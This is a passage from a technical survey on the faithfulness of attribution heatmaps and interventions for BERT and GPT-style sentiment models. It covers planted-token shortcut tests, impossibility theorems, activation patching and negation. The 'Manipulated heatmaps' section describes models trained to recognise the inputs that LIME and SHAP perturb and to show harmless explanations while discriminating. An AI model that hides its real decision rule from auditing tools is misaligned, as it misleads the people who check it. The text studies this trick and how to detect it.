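Attention tracing is almost as reproducible as the other methods, but its scores are little better than chance at finding the words that accuracy depends on. A heatmap can therefore be stable without being faithful. Both copies of the model also started from the same pre-trained BERT, which could keep their scores similar whatever they learned from the reviews.

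Wu and Ong also found that, for words that occur in all four datasets, each of the four methods gave scores that correlated strongly across datasets. They suggest that what BERT learns about sentiment carries over between tasks. The same caution applies here, because if attention tracing shows the same consistency, some of it probably has nothing to do with sentiment.

### How to plant a shortcut

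Neither agreement nor deletion supplies a right answer to compare a heatmap with. Bastings and colleagues create one by teaching the classifier a rule that they have chosen themselves. They add special tokens to BERT's vocabulary, so no natural review can contradict the rule, and test three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** "#0" gives the text one label and "#1" gives it the other.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
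- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts such as the rating "3 / 10".

To make a training example, the researchers take a random review, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule, regardless of the review's content. These examples make the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also insert one of the special tokens into some ordinary reviews and leave the labels unchanged. Otherwise, BERT could learn that the token alone marks an artificial example.

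Two checks then establish that the classifier uses the shortcut. First, it must label almost every text correctly when all the test texts contain the shortcut. BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7% on each of these test sets. Second, a classifier trained only on the original data must do no better than chance on the same texts. It got 50% right, so the rest of the review doesn't indicate the label. The classifiers trained on the shortcut also still worked on ordinary reviews. Their accuracy on SST-2 fell by an average of 0.6 points from 93.1%.

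These checks don't prove that the classifier ignores all other words. "Awful" may still lower the margin a little in a text that "#1" makes positive. The test only requires that the planted tokens matter most. To be safer, Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with texts in which the shortcut always reversed the original label, and got very similar results.

They score each method by precision at k, where k is the number of planted tokens that make up the shortcut:

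$$p@k=\frac{1}{k\,|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\bigl|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap\mathrm{planted}(x)\bigr|$$

D is the set of test texts, and top_k(x) contains the k highest-scoring tokens of text x. For a single planted token, the measure is the share of texts in which that token ranks first. For a pair, a text counts as 1 if both planted tokens are in the top two and as 0.5 if only one is.

### What each method found in BERT

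The table gives the precision for BERT. Integrated gradients explains the logit here, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies in which the unknown-word token replaces removed words.

| Method | SST-2, single | SST-2, context | SST-2, ordered | IMDb, single | IMDb, context | IMDb, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
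| Integrated gradients, [MASK] baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, [PAD] baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The simplest method did best. Integrated gradients has a much stronger theoretical basis, but it scored at most 0.79 on SST-2, or 0.81 when applied to the probability instead of the logit.

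LIME was nearly perfect on single tokens but weaker on pairs, and its precision scores understate the difference. Bastings and colleagues also measured how many of the top-ranked tokens a reader must check, on average, to find all the planted ones. On IMDb with the token-in-context rule, the average was 97 for LIME and 2 for the gradient norm. LIME often ranked one planted token near the top and the other much lower, so a developer would see only half of the rule and probably misunderstand it.

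The gradient norm did less well on an LSTM trained on SST-2 than on BERT. On the LSTM, it scored 0.95 for single tokens and about 0.50 for both kinds of pair, while gradient times input scored 1.00, 0.76 and 0.92. Bastings and colleagues suspect that residual connections make BERT's gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

Gradient times input looks much worse here than in Wu and Ong's deletion test, but the two studies use the name for different scores. Wu and Ong take the norm of the 768 products, which is never negative, while Bastings and colleagues add the products up, so large positive and negative ones can cancel.

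### The effect of the baseline and other settings

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients has exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all six columns, and both methods do badly. BERT's first LayerNorm is a likely cause of the identical precision. It rescales each token's embedding, which largely undoes the shrinking along the path to zero. The rest of the network then receives nearly the same input at every point, so averaging over the path adds almost nothing.

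[MASK] was a better baseline than [PAD] in most columns, but in the first, [PAD] scored 0.79 and [MASK] 0.71. A developer who tested only single tokens on SST-2 would have chosen [PAD], even though its precision for ordered pairs was only 0.14. Adding steps does not fix a bad baseline, since going from 100 steps to 1,000 changed almost none of these results.

LIME's results also depend on its settings. Using [MASK] instead of the unknown-word token lowered its precision for a token in context on SST-2 from 0.88 to 0.62. Bastings and colleagues point out that BERT was fine-tuned on text in which some words were replaced with the unknown-word token but none with [MASK]. Increasing the number of altered copies from 100 to 1,000 raised precision for ordered pairs on IMDb from 0.44 to 0.70, but using 3,000 raised it only to 0.71.

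A poor setting can make a whole approach look useless. Another research group used gradients to look for single tokens planted in SST-2 and found them only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this to averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking their norm.

### From planted tokens to "not"

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens could determine BERT's label. The recommendation seems sound for that purpose, but extending it to heatmaps of negation would be a mistake.

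One reason is that the gradient norm has no sign. A planted token always supports the label that the classifier predicts, and a signed method must get this direction right to rank the token first. The gradient norm gets full credit without giving a direction. In "not bad", a reader mostly wants to know which way each word pushes the prediction. The deletion test on the specially fine-tuned RoBERTa rewards correct signs, and its result on SST-2 was nearly the opposite of the planted-word result, with signed occlusion doing about four times as well as the gradient norm.

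The planted tokens also differ from natural words because they are new to BERT in fine-tuning, where they are used only for the rule, whereas "not" occurs in many sentences with either label. The rules differ from negation too, since none of the three shortcuts contains a reversal. In the toy function for "not bad", −n − 3b + 6nb, "bad" has its own effect and "not" reverses it. For a planted pair with tokens a and b, a margin of 6ab would describe a text whose label depends on both tokens together and on neither alone.

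To test whether a heatmap shows negation, researchers could plant a token that reverses the label of any review it appears in. But the correct heatmap would also have to include the review's own cue words, and nobody knows in advance which of these the classifier uses. Bastings and colleagues mention that an existing word could serve as the shortcut. For example, "not" could signal the negative label if no positive example contains it. This would make "not" a cue word, so it still would not test whether a heatmap shows negation.

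Jukić and colleagues object more generally that planted tokens provide the right answer for only a few tokens in each text. A method could rank those few tokens first, order all the other words randomly and still have a precision of 1.

Every figure in the table comes from one trained model and one run. The gap between 0.99 and 0.29 would very likely remain if the experiment were repeated, but a gap between 0.99 and 0.98 is no evidence of a real difference.

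### Manipulated heatmaps

Nobody trained the classifiers discussed so far to make their heatmaps misleading. Sarpong and Commey review research on two kinds of deliberate manipulation, none of it about BERT.

In the first kind, an attacker changes the input so slightly that the prediction stays almost the same while a gradient heatmap changes drastically. These attacks exploit ReLU networks, which compute functions made of many flat pieces. When the input crosses from one piece to the next, the output hardly moves, but the gradient can jump. This threat seems smaller for BERT because its activation function is smooth and because a reviewer can only swap whole words, not shift an embedding by a tiny amount.

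The second kind changes the model, and it is more worrying for text. Slack and colleagues showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on real data while its LIME and KernelSHAP explanations look harmless. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, and a model that can recognise these inputs can treat them differently. For example, a sentiment classifier could label complete reviews by whether they contain the name "eastwood", but switch to words such as "wonderful" and "dreadful" whenever it detects [MASK] or a gap. Nearly all the texts LIME tests have missing words, so its heatmap would highlight the sentiment words instead of "eastwood".

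A tester can expose this trick by replacing "eastwood" with another name in a complete review. The new text looks like any other review, so the classifier has no cue to switch its behaviour, and the label changes if the name determined it. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend that attribution methods run the model only on realistic inputs.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even without an attacker, people may be unable to answer their questions about a model using some attribution scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete (the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output) and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

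The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the output behaves when one input changes a little, for instance whether it rises or falls. It has two further conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the actual input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this condition.

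Suppose the person uses the scores to decide between two behaviours. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit, so the scores add nothing.

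An example with one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0, the actual value is 1, and two models both output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the actual value. From 0 to 0.9, each model's output rises in a straight line, reaching 1.5 in the first model and 2.5 in the second. Between 0.9 and 1.1, the first model has a slope of 5 and the second has a slope of −5. Completeness requires the input's score to equal the total change in output, which is 2 for both models. The score therefore doesn't show whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. With linearity, the same construction works for one input among many.

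The theorem shows that, without further assumptions about the model, a positive SHAP or integrated-gradients score doesn't guarantee that more of the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the input has no effect. In the earlier toy classifier, for example, "bad" has a Shapley value of 0 in "not bad", but removing it flips the label.

The theorem covers the least favourable model, so heatmaps for a classifier fine-tuned on reviews may be much better than a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on trained networks, using five tabular and three image datasets but no text. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

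The theorem also assumes continuous inputs, so it must be applied to text with care. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to inputs with more than a few distinct values. Each position in a BERT input can hold any of 30,000 tokens, so the extension probably covers questions about replacing a word with other words. The theorem as stated doesn't cover questions about whether a word is present or absent, because these involve only two values.

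The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores of a single complete and linear method. It does not compare methods, so Sarpong and Commey overstate it when they cite it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

Gradients correctly describe the effects of sufficiently small changes, and most methods work on linear models. Running the model repeatedly on the changes of interest is more useful. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough runs can identify an input with no local effect as reliably as desired, if the model's steepness is limited. In an example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of the cases in which the output changes, with no false alarms. Text can be easier because the alternatives are finite. Trying every token in BERT's vocabulary in place of "eastwood" takes about 30,000 runs, and trying 20 other names takes 20.

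*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, single-feature scores can fail even for very simple functions, while scores for groups of features can succeed. This is another reason to score "not bad" as a phrase. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on there being equally good models that rank the features differently. For example, if one fine-tuned copy of BERT relies more on "dull" and another relies more on "boring", no single ranking can be faithful to both.

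### What a heatmap's author should disclose

Many of the conflicts in this section are hard to interpret because heatmaps rarely come with the settings used to produce them. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that reports attribution scores. The right-hand column applies it to a BERT sentiment classifier.

| Item | What to disclose for a BERT heatmap |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The fine-tuned copy and its training data; logit, probability or loss |
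| 2. Features and display | Tokens or whole words; how pieces merge; signs, scaling and colours |
| 3. Baseline | Zero vector, [PAD], [MASK] or another reference |
| 4. Meaning of absence | Deletion, masking or sampled replacements |
| 5. Path or sampling | The path and number of steps, or the way of choosing subsets of words |
| 6. Axioms | Which properties hold, such as completeness, and which do not |
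| 7. Approximation | Number of runs, random seeds and variation between them |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the heatmap changes when the model has random weights or learned from shuffled labels |
| 9. Evidence | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| 10. Known failures | Weaknesses likely to matter here, such as unnatural masked texts |

The list is a proposal by Sarpong and Commey, not an agreed standard. The first five items would be enough to show that the "eastwood" heatmaps measure different things. Item 8 checks for methods that produce much the same heatmap whatever the classifier has learned, though a method can pass and still be uninformative.

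Item 9 is the weakest because a single deletion score is enough to meet its faithfulness requirement. An author could complete the whole checklist without showing that the method finds a word the classifier is known to use. For BERT, a sensible addition would be a test with planted tokens that includes at least one two-token rule, since single-token tests made both LIME and the [PAD] baseline look better than they were.

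## Comparing heatmaps with interventions inside the model

Replacing "eastwood" with other names shows whether a classifier uses the name, but not where in the network the name takes effect or how. A heatmap has the same limitation, because it gives each token one score for the whole computation. Suppose two classifiers both label "the film was not good" negative. In the first, information from "not" reaches the vector at "good" in an early layer and turns it negative. In the second, that vector stays positive through all 12 layers, and [CLS] receives a separate negative contribution from "not". If the two classifiers give the same margin for every version of the sentence, their occlusion and Shapley heatmaps are identical.

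An intervention can distinguish these classifiers because it changes a value inside the model during a run and measures the effect on the output. Restoring the positive vector for "good" in a middle layer would undo most of the negation in the first classifier but have no effect in the second.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is an intervention that copies internal values from a run on one text into a run on another. For "the film was good" and "the film was not good", it works as follows:

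1. Run the classifier on "the film was good" and save every token's vector after every layer. Suppose the margin is 3.
2. Run it on "the film was not good". Suppose the margin is −2.
3. Run it on "the film was not good" again, but after layer 6, overwrite the vector at "good" with the one saved from the first run. Layers 7 to 12 then continue as usual.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two margins the patch restores.
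5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every token and layer.

The share restored is

$$r=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{not good}}}{m_{\text{good}}-m_{\text{not good}}}$$

If the patched margin is 1, r is 3/5, or 60%. In that case, much of the effect of "not" passes through the vector at "good" after layer 6. The rest may already have reached [CLS] or may still be at the position of "not".

The two sentences differ in length, so "not" has no counterpart in the first one and "good" has a different position vector in each. A simple remedy is to use "the film was so good" as the first sentence. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) describes the same three kinds of run and collects the effects in a grid of tokens and layers. An invented grid for the pair with "so" might look like this, leaving out the other tokens:

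| Patch applied | At "not" | At "good" | At [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the input embedding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After layer 4 | 55% | 35% | 5% |
| After layer 8 | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| After layer 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

We know the results in the first and last rows in advance, because replacing the embedding of "not" with that of "so" turns one sentence into the other, and because the classifier uses only [CLS] after the last layer. The rows in between show the route the information takes, here from "not" through "good" to [CLS].

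Only the first row is directly comparable with a heatmap, because each position there still contains just its own word. BERT mixes its tokens' vectors in every layer, so the 50% at "good" after layer 8 is an effect of "not" that has moved to that position. It does not support a heatmap in which "good" is dark.

The first row also shows 0% for "good" because both sentences contain the word. To check a heatmap's score for "good", a researcher needs another pair, such as "not good" and "not bad". With one such pair for each word, the researcher can rank the words by input effect and compare that ranking with the heatmap's using rank correlation. If the heatmap gives "not" a low score even though swapping it changes the label, the deeper rows may explain why. For example, "not" may work by drawing attention away from "good", an effect missed by methods that treat attention weights as constant.

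The complete grid for this seven-token input takes 91 patched runs, and a 200-token review takes 2,600. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each vector by the gradient of the margin:

$$\Delta m\approx g\cdot(a_{\text{saved}}-a_{\text{current}})$$

Attribution patching is gradient times input with the other sentence as the baseline, so it can fail where the margin is flat. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with terms from layer-wise relevance propagation and measures how well both estimates correlate with actual patching. Both estimates are attribution scores, so neither is a good independent check on a heatmap.

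### Where GPT-2 and Pythia hold sentiment

Most research that uses interventions to locate sentiment studies language models that predict the next word. These models process each token using only earlier tokens as context, while BERT can use the whole text.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looks for a single direction in the vectors of GPT-2 and Pythia that separates positive from negative words. The simplest of its five methods subtracts the average vector of negative adjectives from the average vector of positive ones. The dot product of this direction with any token's vector gives that token a sentiment value. All five methods found similar directions.

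To test whether the models use this direction, Tigges and colleagues patched only the sentiment value. With a direction d of length one, a current vector a and a vector b from the other text, the patched vector is

$$a'=a+(d\cdot b-d\cdot a)\,d$$

They did this for 460 pairs of SST phrases that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly. Patching a single layer reversed the prediction in 53.5% of cases with the best direction, 17.4% with the simple difference of averages and 0.6% with a random direction. They had trained the best direction to reverse predictions, but on template sentences rather than SST, so its lead isn't just from fitting the test data. The direction clearly matters, though changing it in one layer failed to reverse the prediction in nearly half the pairs.

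The sentiment value of a negated word also changes across GPT-2's layers. In "You never fail", the vector at "fail" starts negative and becomes positive in later layers. Across 27 examples, the value switched between negative and positive from the first layer to the tenth in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method. This shows that "fail" has no single sentiment inside the model, but the test measured the values without changing them, so it can't establish that GPT-2 uses the reversed value.

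In the same experiments, Tigges and colleagues found sentiment stored at tokens that express none themselves, such as commas. They gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then asked how one of the two feels about an invitation. They patched the attention values at the phrases that state these preferences, keeping the attention weights fixed so that the model couldn't attend elsewhere. Patching only the commas reduced the difference between the two answers' logits by 37%, almost as much as the 38% reduction from patching the words before them.

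Information stored at punctuation matters more over longer distances. When the statement of preference ended with a full stop and the question followed directly, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the words. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio rose to 1.15.

The test used SST reviews that contained at least one comma and that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half the full drop. The commas look less important when measured by the logit difference, which fell by 71% with the direction removed from every token and by 18% with it removed only at the commas.

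A heatmap can't separate a comma's own contribution from its role in storing information from other words. Deleting the comma removes both, so the comma may get a high removal score even though it expresses no opinion. Tigges and colleagues compare these commas to [CLS] in BERT. BERT may rely on punctuation less than Pythia does because it has [CLS], but experiments on Pythia can't show whether it does.

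### Early and late layers in GPT-2

*Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, December 2025) tested whether GPT-2 detects sentiment words first and takes account of context later. The results supported the first part. Swapping a positive word's activations for a negative word's had the largest effect in GPT-2's first four layers (0 to 3), and the effect was larger at the sentiment word than at other words. The effects in these layers also varied little between contexts, with an average variability of 0.038, compared with 0.356 in later layers.

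The second part used 8,000 sentence pairs with changes such as negation, sarcasm and intensifiers. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%, although Hatua had expected the effects to peak in the middle layers. Simple negation and sarcasm peaked in the last layer. Comparisons, double negation and changes of domain, such as "haunting" applied to a horror film or a romantic comedy, peaked in the first three layers.

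Hatua's results are not entirely consistent. The paper reports that seven of 15 phenomena peak early, but also that layers 9 to 11 are the top three for 13 of the 15. Both can be true only if "peak" and "top" refer to different measures. The paper also gives the number of phenomena as both 14 and 15, and lists the contrast between "would have been outstanding" and "was outstanding" among both the early and the late ones.

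Hatua measured the effects with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict sentiment from GPT-2's final layer. The probe was 95% accurate, but GPT-2 may not use the information the probe detects to choose its next word. Changes in the last layers also pass through few other layers before reaching the probe, so their large effects may partly reflect the probe's position. The evidence that early layers detect sentiment words is stronger because this bias favors late layers.

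### Evidence from BERT and RoBERTa

Much of the evidence on BERT comes from reading its layers without changing them. *FinBERT* (2019) classified the sentiment of financial texts from [CLS] at different layers and got 76% right with the first layer, 82% with the sixth and 86% with the twelfth. *GoEmotions* (2020) kept BERT's parameters fixed and found that an emotion classifier drew about equally on all layers. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) reports features in layer 12 of a fine-tuned BERT that respond to one sentiment and hardly to the other, but this finding is based on a few example sentences.

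A probe may detect information that does not affect the model's output. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) shows this on a grammar task. Probes could detect relative clause boundaries in all of BERT's layers, but only changes to this information in the middle layers affected BERT's choice of verb form.

The closest intervention on sentiment in this family of models targets individual neurons in RoBERTa. *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) ranked neurons by how well their activations alone predicted the label, using SST-2 and IMDb among other datasets. *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023) then set the top neurons to zero, which reduced accuracy on IMDb much more than zeroing random neurons did. This shows that the neurons matter, but it doesn't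 show which words activate them or how they respond to "not".

*Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (Kletz, Candito and Amsili, 2024) looks for traces of "not" in the vectors of other tokens. It uses 40,000 sentences with exactly one "not" and 40,000 without any. The researchers picked one token from each sentence, excluding "not" and auxiliary verbs such as "did", and trained a probe to tell from that token's vector whether the sentence contained "not". The probe was right 74.3% of the time with BERT-base and 76.6% with RoBERTa-large, compared with 50% for guessing.

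Accuracy fell with distance from "not". At equal distances, it was slightly higher for tokens within the part of the sentence that "not" negates. Kletz and colleagues found that other words also leave clearer traces within their own clause, so this difference may come from BERT mixing words more within clauses rather than from it encoding what "not" applies to. Although these were pre-trained models not fine-tuned for sentiment, the traces are another reason not to treat the vector at "film" as information about "film" alone.

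The best intervention evidence on negation in BERT comes not from sentiment classification but from deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) uses sentence pairs that differ in one word. "Holding flowers" implies "holding plants", but "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers". A BERT trained on a standard dataset got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right, but only 2.2% of those with it. After further training on negated pairs, it got 90.0% right on negated pairs with words that were not negated in the training data.

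They then asked whether BERT solves the task in two steps, first computing how the two words are related and then reversing the relation if "not" is present. Probes could read the word relation at almost all of the 36 positions tested, so they could not show where BERT uses it. They chose the position that looked most promising in preliminary tests, the changed word in the second sentence after layer 3, and swapped its vectors between every pair of examples, about seven million times. If BERT stores the relation there and applies "not" later, the output should change exactly when the swapped-in relation differs from the original.

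It did so consistently within several groups of examples, the largest containing 98 of the 2,678. Even a group of 20 would almost never arise by chance. The result is good evidence that BERT can store a word's meaning and reverse it later, but the largest group covers less than 4% of the data. Geiger and colleagues point out that BERT may use different positions for different sentences and that swapping whole vectors may be too coarse. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) later searched parts of the vectors in layers 7, 9 and 11 of a BERT trained on the same kind of data.

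A sentiment classifier could work similarly, with an early positive value for "good" that "not" later reverses. This would fit the path Lu and colleagues found from "bad" to the positive label in "not bad", but so far it is only an analogy.

### How language models process "not"

A model could negate a word in at least two ways. It could suppress the word's usual effect, or it could build a new representation of the whole phrase, so that "not bad" acts much like "decent". Both could give "not bad" the same margin, and a heatmap based on outputs would then look the same.

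*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of both in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Its 648 prompts asked for an example of something that lacks a property, such as an animal that is not an amphibian. In Llama, information about "not" reached the position of the negated word by layer 4. Attention in the middle layers, especially around layer 14, then carried a representation of the negated phrase to the end of the prompt. For "not gas", for example, this representation raised the scores of words such as "solid".

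To compare the two mechanisms, they projected the output of attention in layers 10 to 18 onto the vocabulary and had another language model check the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed words in each layer. In more than 80% of the examples, at least one promoted word fitted the negated phrase. In more than 30%, at least one suppressed word was related to the original concept. The 80% figure is lenient, because one match among up to 90 words was enough. Comparing the two percentages is fairer, because both mechanisms were tested the same way, and the comparison favours construction.

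Adding "not" shifted Llama's output in the right direction in 97.4% of the prompts, but the model favored the correct answer in only 50.5%. Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in later layers, which promotes words that commonly occur with the concept. When they blocked these layers from collecting information from other words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%. They started the blocking at whichever layer gave the best result on these same prompts, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated, but it appeared in all six models they tested.

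If something similar happens in a sentiment classifier, a heatmap could be right about the output and still lead a developer to the wrong repair. Suppose the middle layers represent "not bad" as praise, but a later layer overrides this because "bad" is usually negative. The heatmap would correctly show "bad" driving the negative label. The developer might conclude that the model can't process negation, when the only repair needed is to stop the later layer from overriding the correct intermediate result.

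In October 2026, Yoon, Lim and colleagues gave more weight to suppression in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* They compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that contain "not". Eight recent models repeated their original correct answer to the negated questions in 37% to 71% of cases, and the open models did so more often when they had been more confident in that answer.

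Activation patching on Gemma 3-12B showed that "not" affects the end of the prompt mostly through other words. The direct route had an effect of only 1.3%, while the main route ran through words such as "the capital of" in layers 8 to 11, then to the final token in layers 22 to 25. There, negation shifted the vector in a similar direction across questions, and subtracting this shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. Later layers weakened retrieval of the original answer, such as "Madrid", and promoted another answer of the same type, such as "Paris". When the suppression was too weak, the model still gave the original answer.

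Both studies found suppression together with promotion of an alternative, but they disagree about which matters more. The tasks may explain part of this disagreement, since "not a gas" describes a category and "not the capital of Spain" only rules out one answer. Sentiment classification differs from both tasks because BERT has only two labels and doesn't need to find a substitute word. The indirect route, in which "not" works by changing the vectors of other tokens, is the finding most likely to apply to sentiment classification.

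### Attribution scores tested against interventions

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared attribution scores with interventions on SST-2 in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They scored internal features of GPT-2 Small, not words. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of GPT-2's layer-7 vectors as a combination of a few of its 32,768 learned patterns.

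Two probes were trained to predict sentiment from the features at the last token. A linear probe got 76% of sentences right, and a small neural network that used 116 of the features got 74% right. The features were then scored with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, measured from an average baseline. The three methods are mathematically identical for the linear probe, so only the small network allows a real comparison.

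To measure a feature's actual effect, they increased it inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". The table gives rank correlations between the scores for the small network and the effects of changing the features at the last token. The first column ignores signs.

| Method | Agreement with integrated gradients | Match with size of effect | Match with direction of effect |
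|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | – | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Correlations between methods ranged from 0.42, for SHAP and gradient times input, to 0.80. The methods correlated much more weakly with the size of the intervention effects, and only the two correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. None of the methods predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the comparison with random sets of 20 features, no result remained significant after correction.

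The mismatch may not be an error in the attribution methods, because the scores explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice between two words. A feature could matter to the probe without influencing that choice, in which case even perfect attribution scores would fail the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison to find out whether the scores describe GPT-2, but it makes the study a weaker test of SHAP than its title suggests.

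They also compared scores for single sentences with averages over 2,000 sentences. Among features active in a sentence, the single-sentence SHAP scores matched the direction of the effects better, with correlations of 0.14 against −0.31 for the linear probe and 0.09 against −0.44 for the small network. For the small network, the averages matched the size of the effects better, at 0.37 against 0.08. Averaging lost information about direction, as it does for a word like "very", but with correlations of only 0.14 and 0.09, the single-sentence scores aren't reliable either.

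The most useful part of the study tests attribution scores on edits with a known effect. In 100 pairs, Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence. In another 100, they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They checked whether the scores ranked the features changed by the edit above randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen one, so guessing gives 0.5.

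SHAP reached 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions. GPT-2 did respond to the missing words, since the logits moved in the expected direction in 77% of deletions, compared with 70% of insertions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The features for a deleted word may also simply no longer be active, which leaves little for the scores to measure.

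None of these numbers applies to token heatmaps of BERT, but the warning not to count agreement between methods as evidence does. The distinction between size and direction also applies, because a BERT heatmap could highlight the right words but give them the wrong signs. A test on BERT could avoid the study's main weakness by using the classifier's own margin for both the attribution scores and the interventions.

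The result for deletions is relevant to missing negators. If a reviewer leaves out "not" by mistake, the heatmap has no token to colour, and the remaining words may not reveal what changed. Comparing the margins with and without "not" would show the effect of the omission.

### Where interventions can mislead

A patched run can put the model in a state that no real text produces. If "good" gets its vector from the plain sentence after layer 6 while [CLS] already contains information about "not", the two vectors hold conflicting information. Setting vectors to zero can be worse, because the later layers may never have received anything similar in training. Tigges and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing each comma's vector with the average comma vector. Accuracy fell by 19%, close to the 18% drop when they removed only the sentiment direction, which makes it less likely that either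 drop came from putting the model in an unrealistic state.

Backup routes can hide an effect, as repeated words do in occlusion. If each copy in "awful, awful" has its own route through the network, patching neutral values into one route changes nothing, but patching one negative route into a neutral text gives the full margin of −3. Researchers should patch in both directions because a null result in one doesn't prove that the route is unused. A patch can also activate a normally inactive route, making its effect look like part of the usual computation.

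Patching results depend as much on the chosen pair of sentences as on the patch itself. Comparing "The film was good" with "The film was bad" would locate the effect of the cue word, while adding "not" would locate the effect of the negator. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) even says that the altered prompt essentially defines the task under study. Results can also vary with the output measure and the size of the patched part, so *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) advises against treating them as a complete account of a model's algorithm.

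Two studies of GPT-2 Small show how large this dependence can be. Hatua found that simple negation has its strongest effect in the last layer. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traced negation to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. That study used sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", and measured next-word probability instead of using a sentiment probe, so both locations could be right for their own task.

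Even within the second study, switching off the selected heads made GPT-2 less sensitive to negation on the researchers' own sentences but slightly more sensitive on 360 pairs from another dataset. Al Mofael and colleagues take this as evidence that the same heads are involved in both cases. They may be right, but a developer who wanted to improve how the model handles negation would not know in which direction to adjust those heads.
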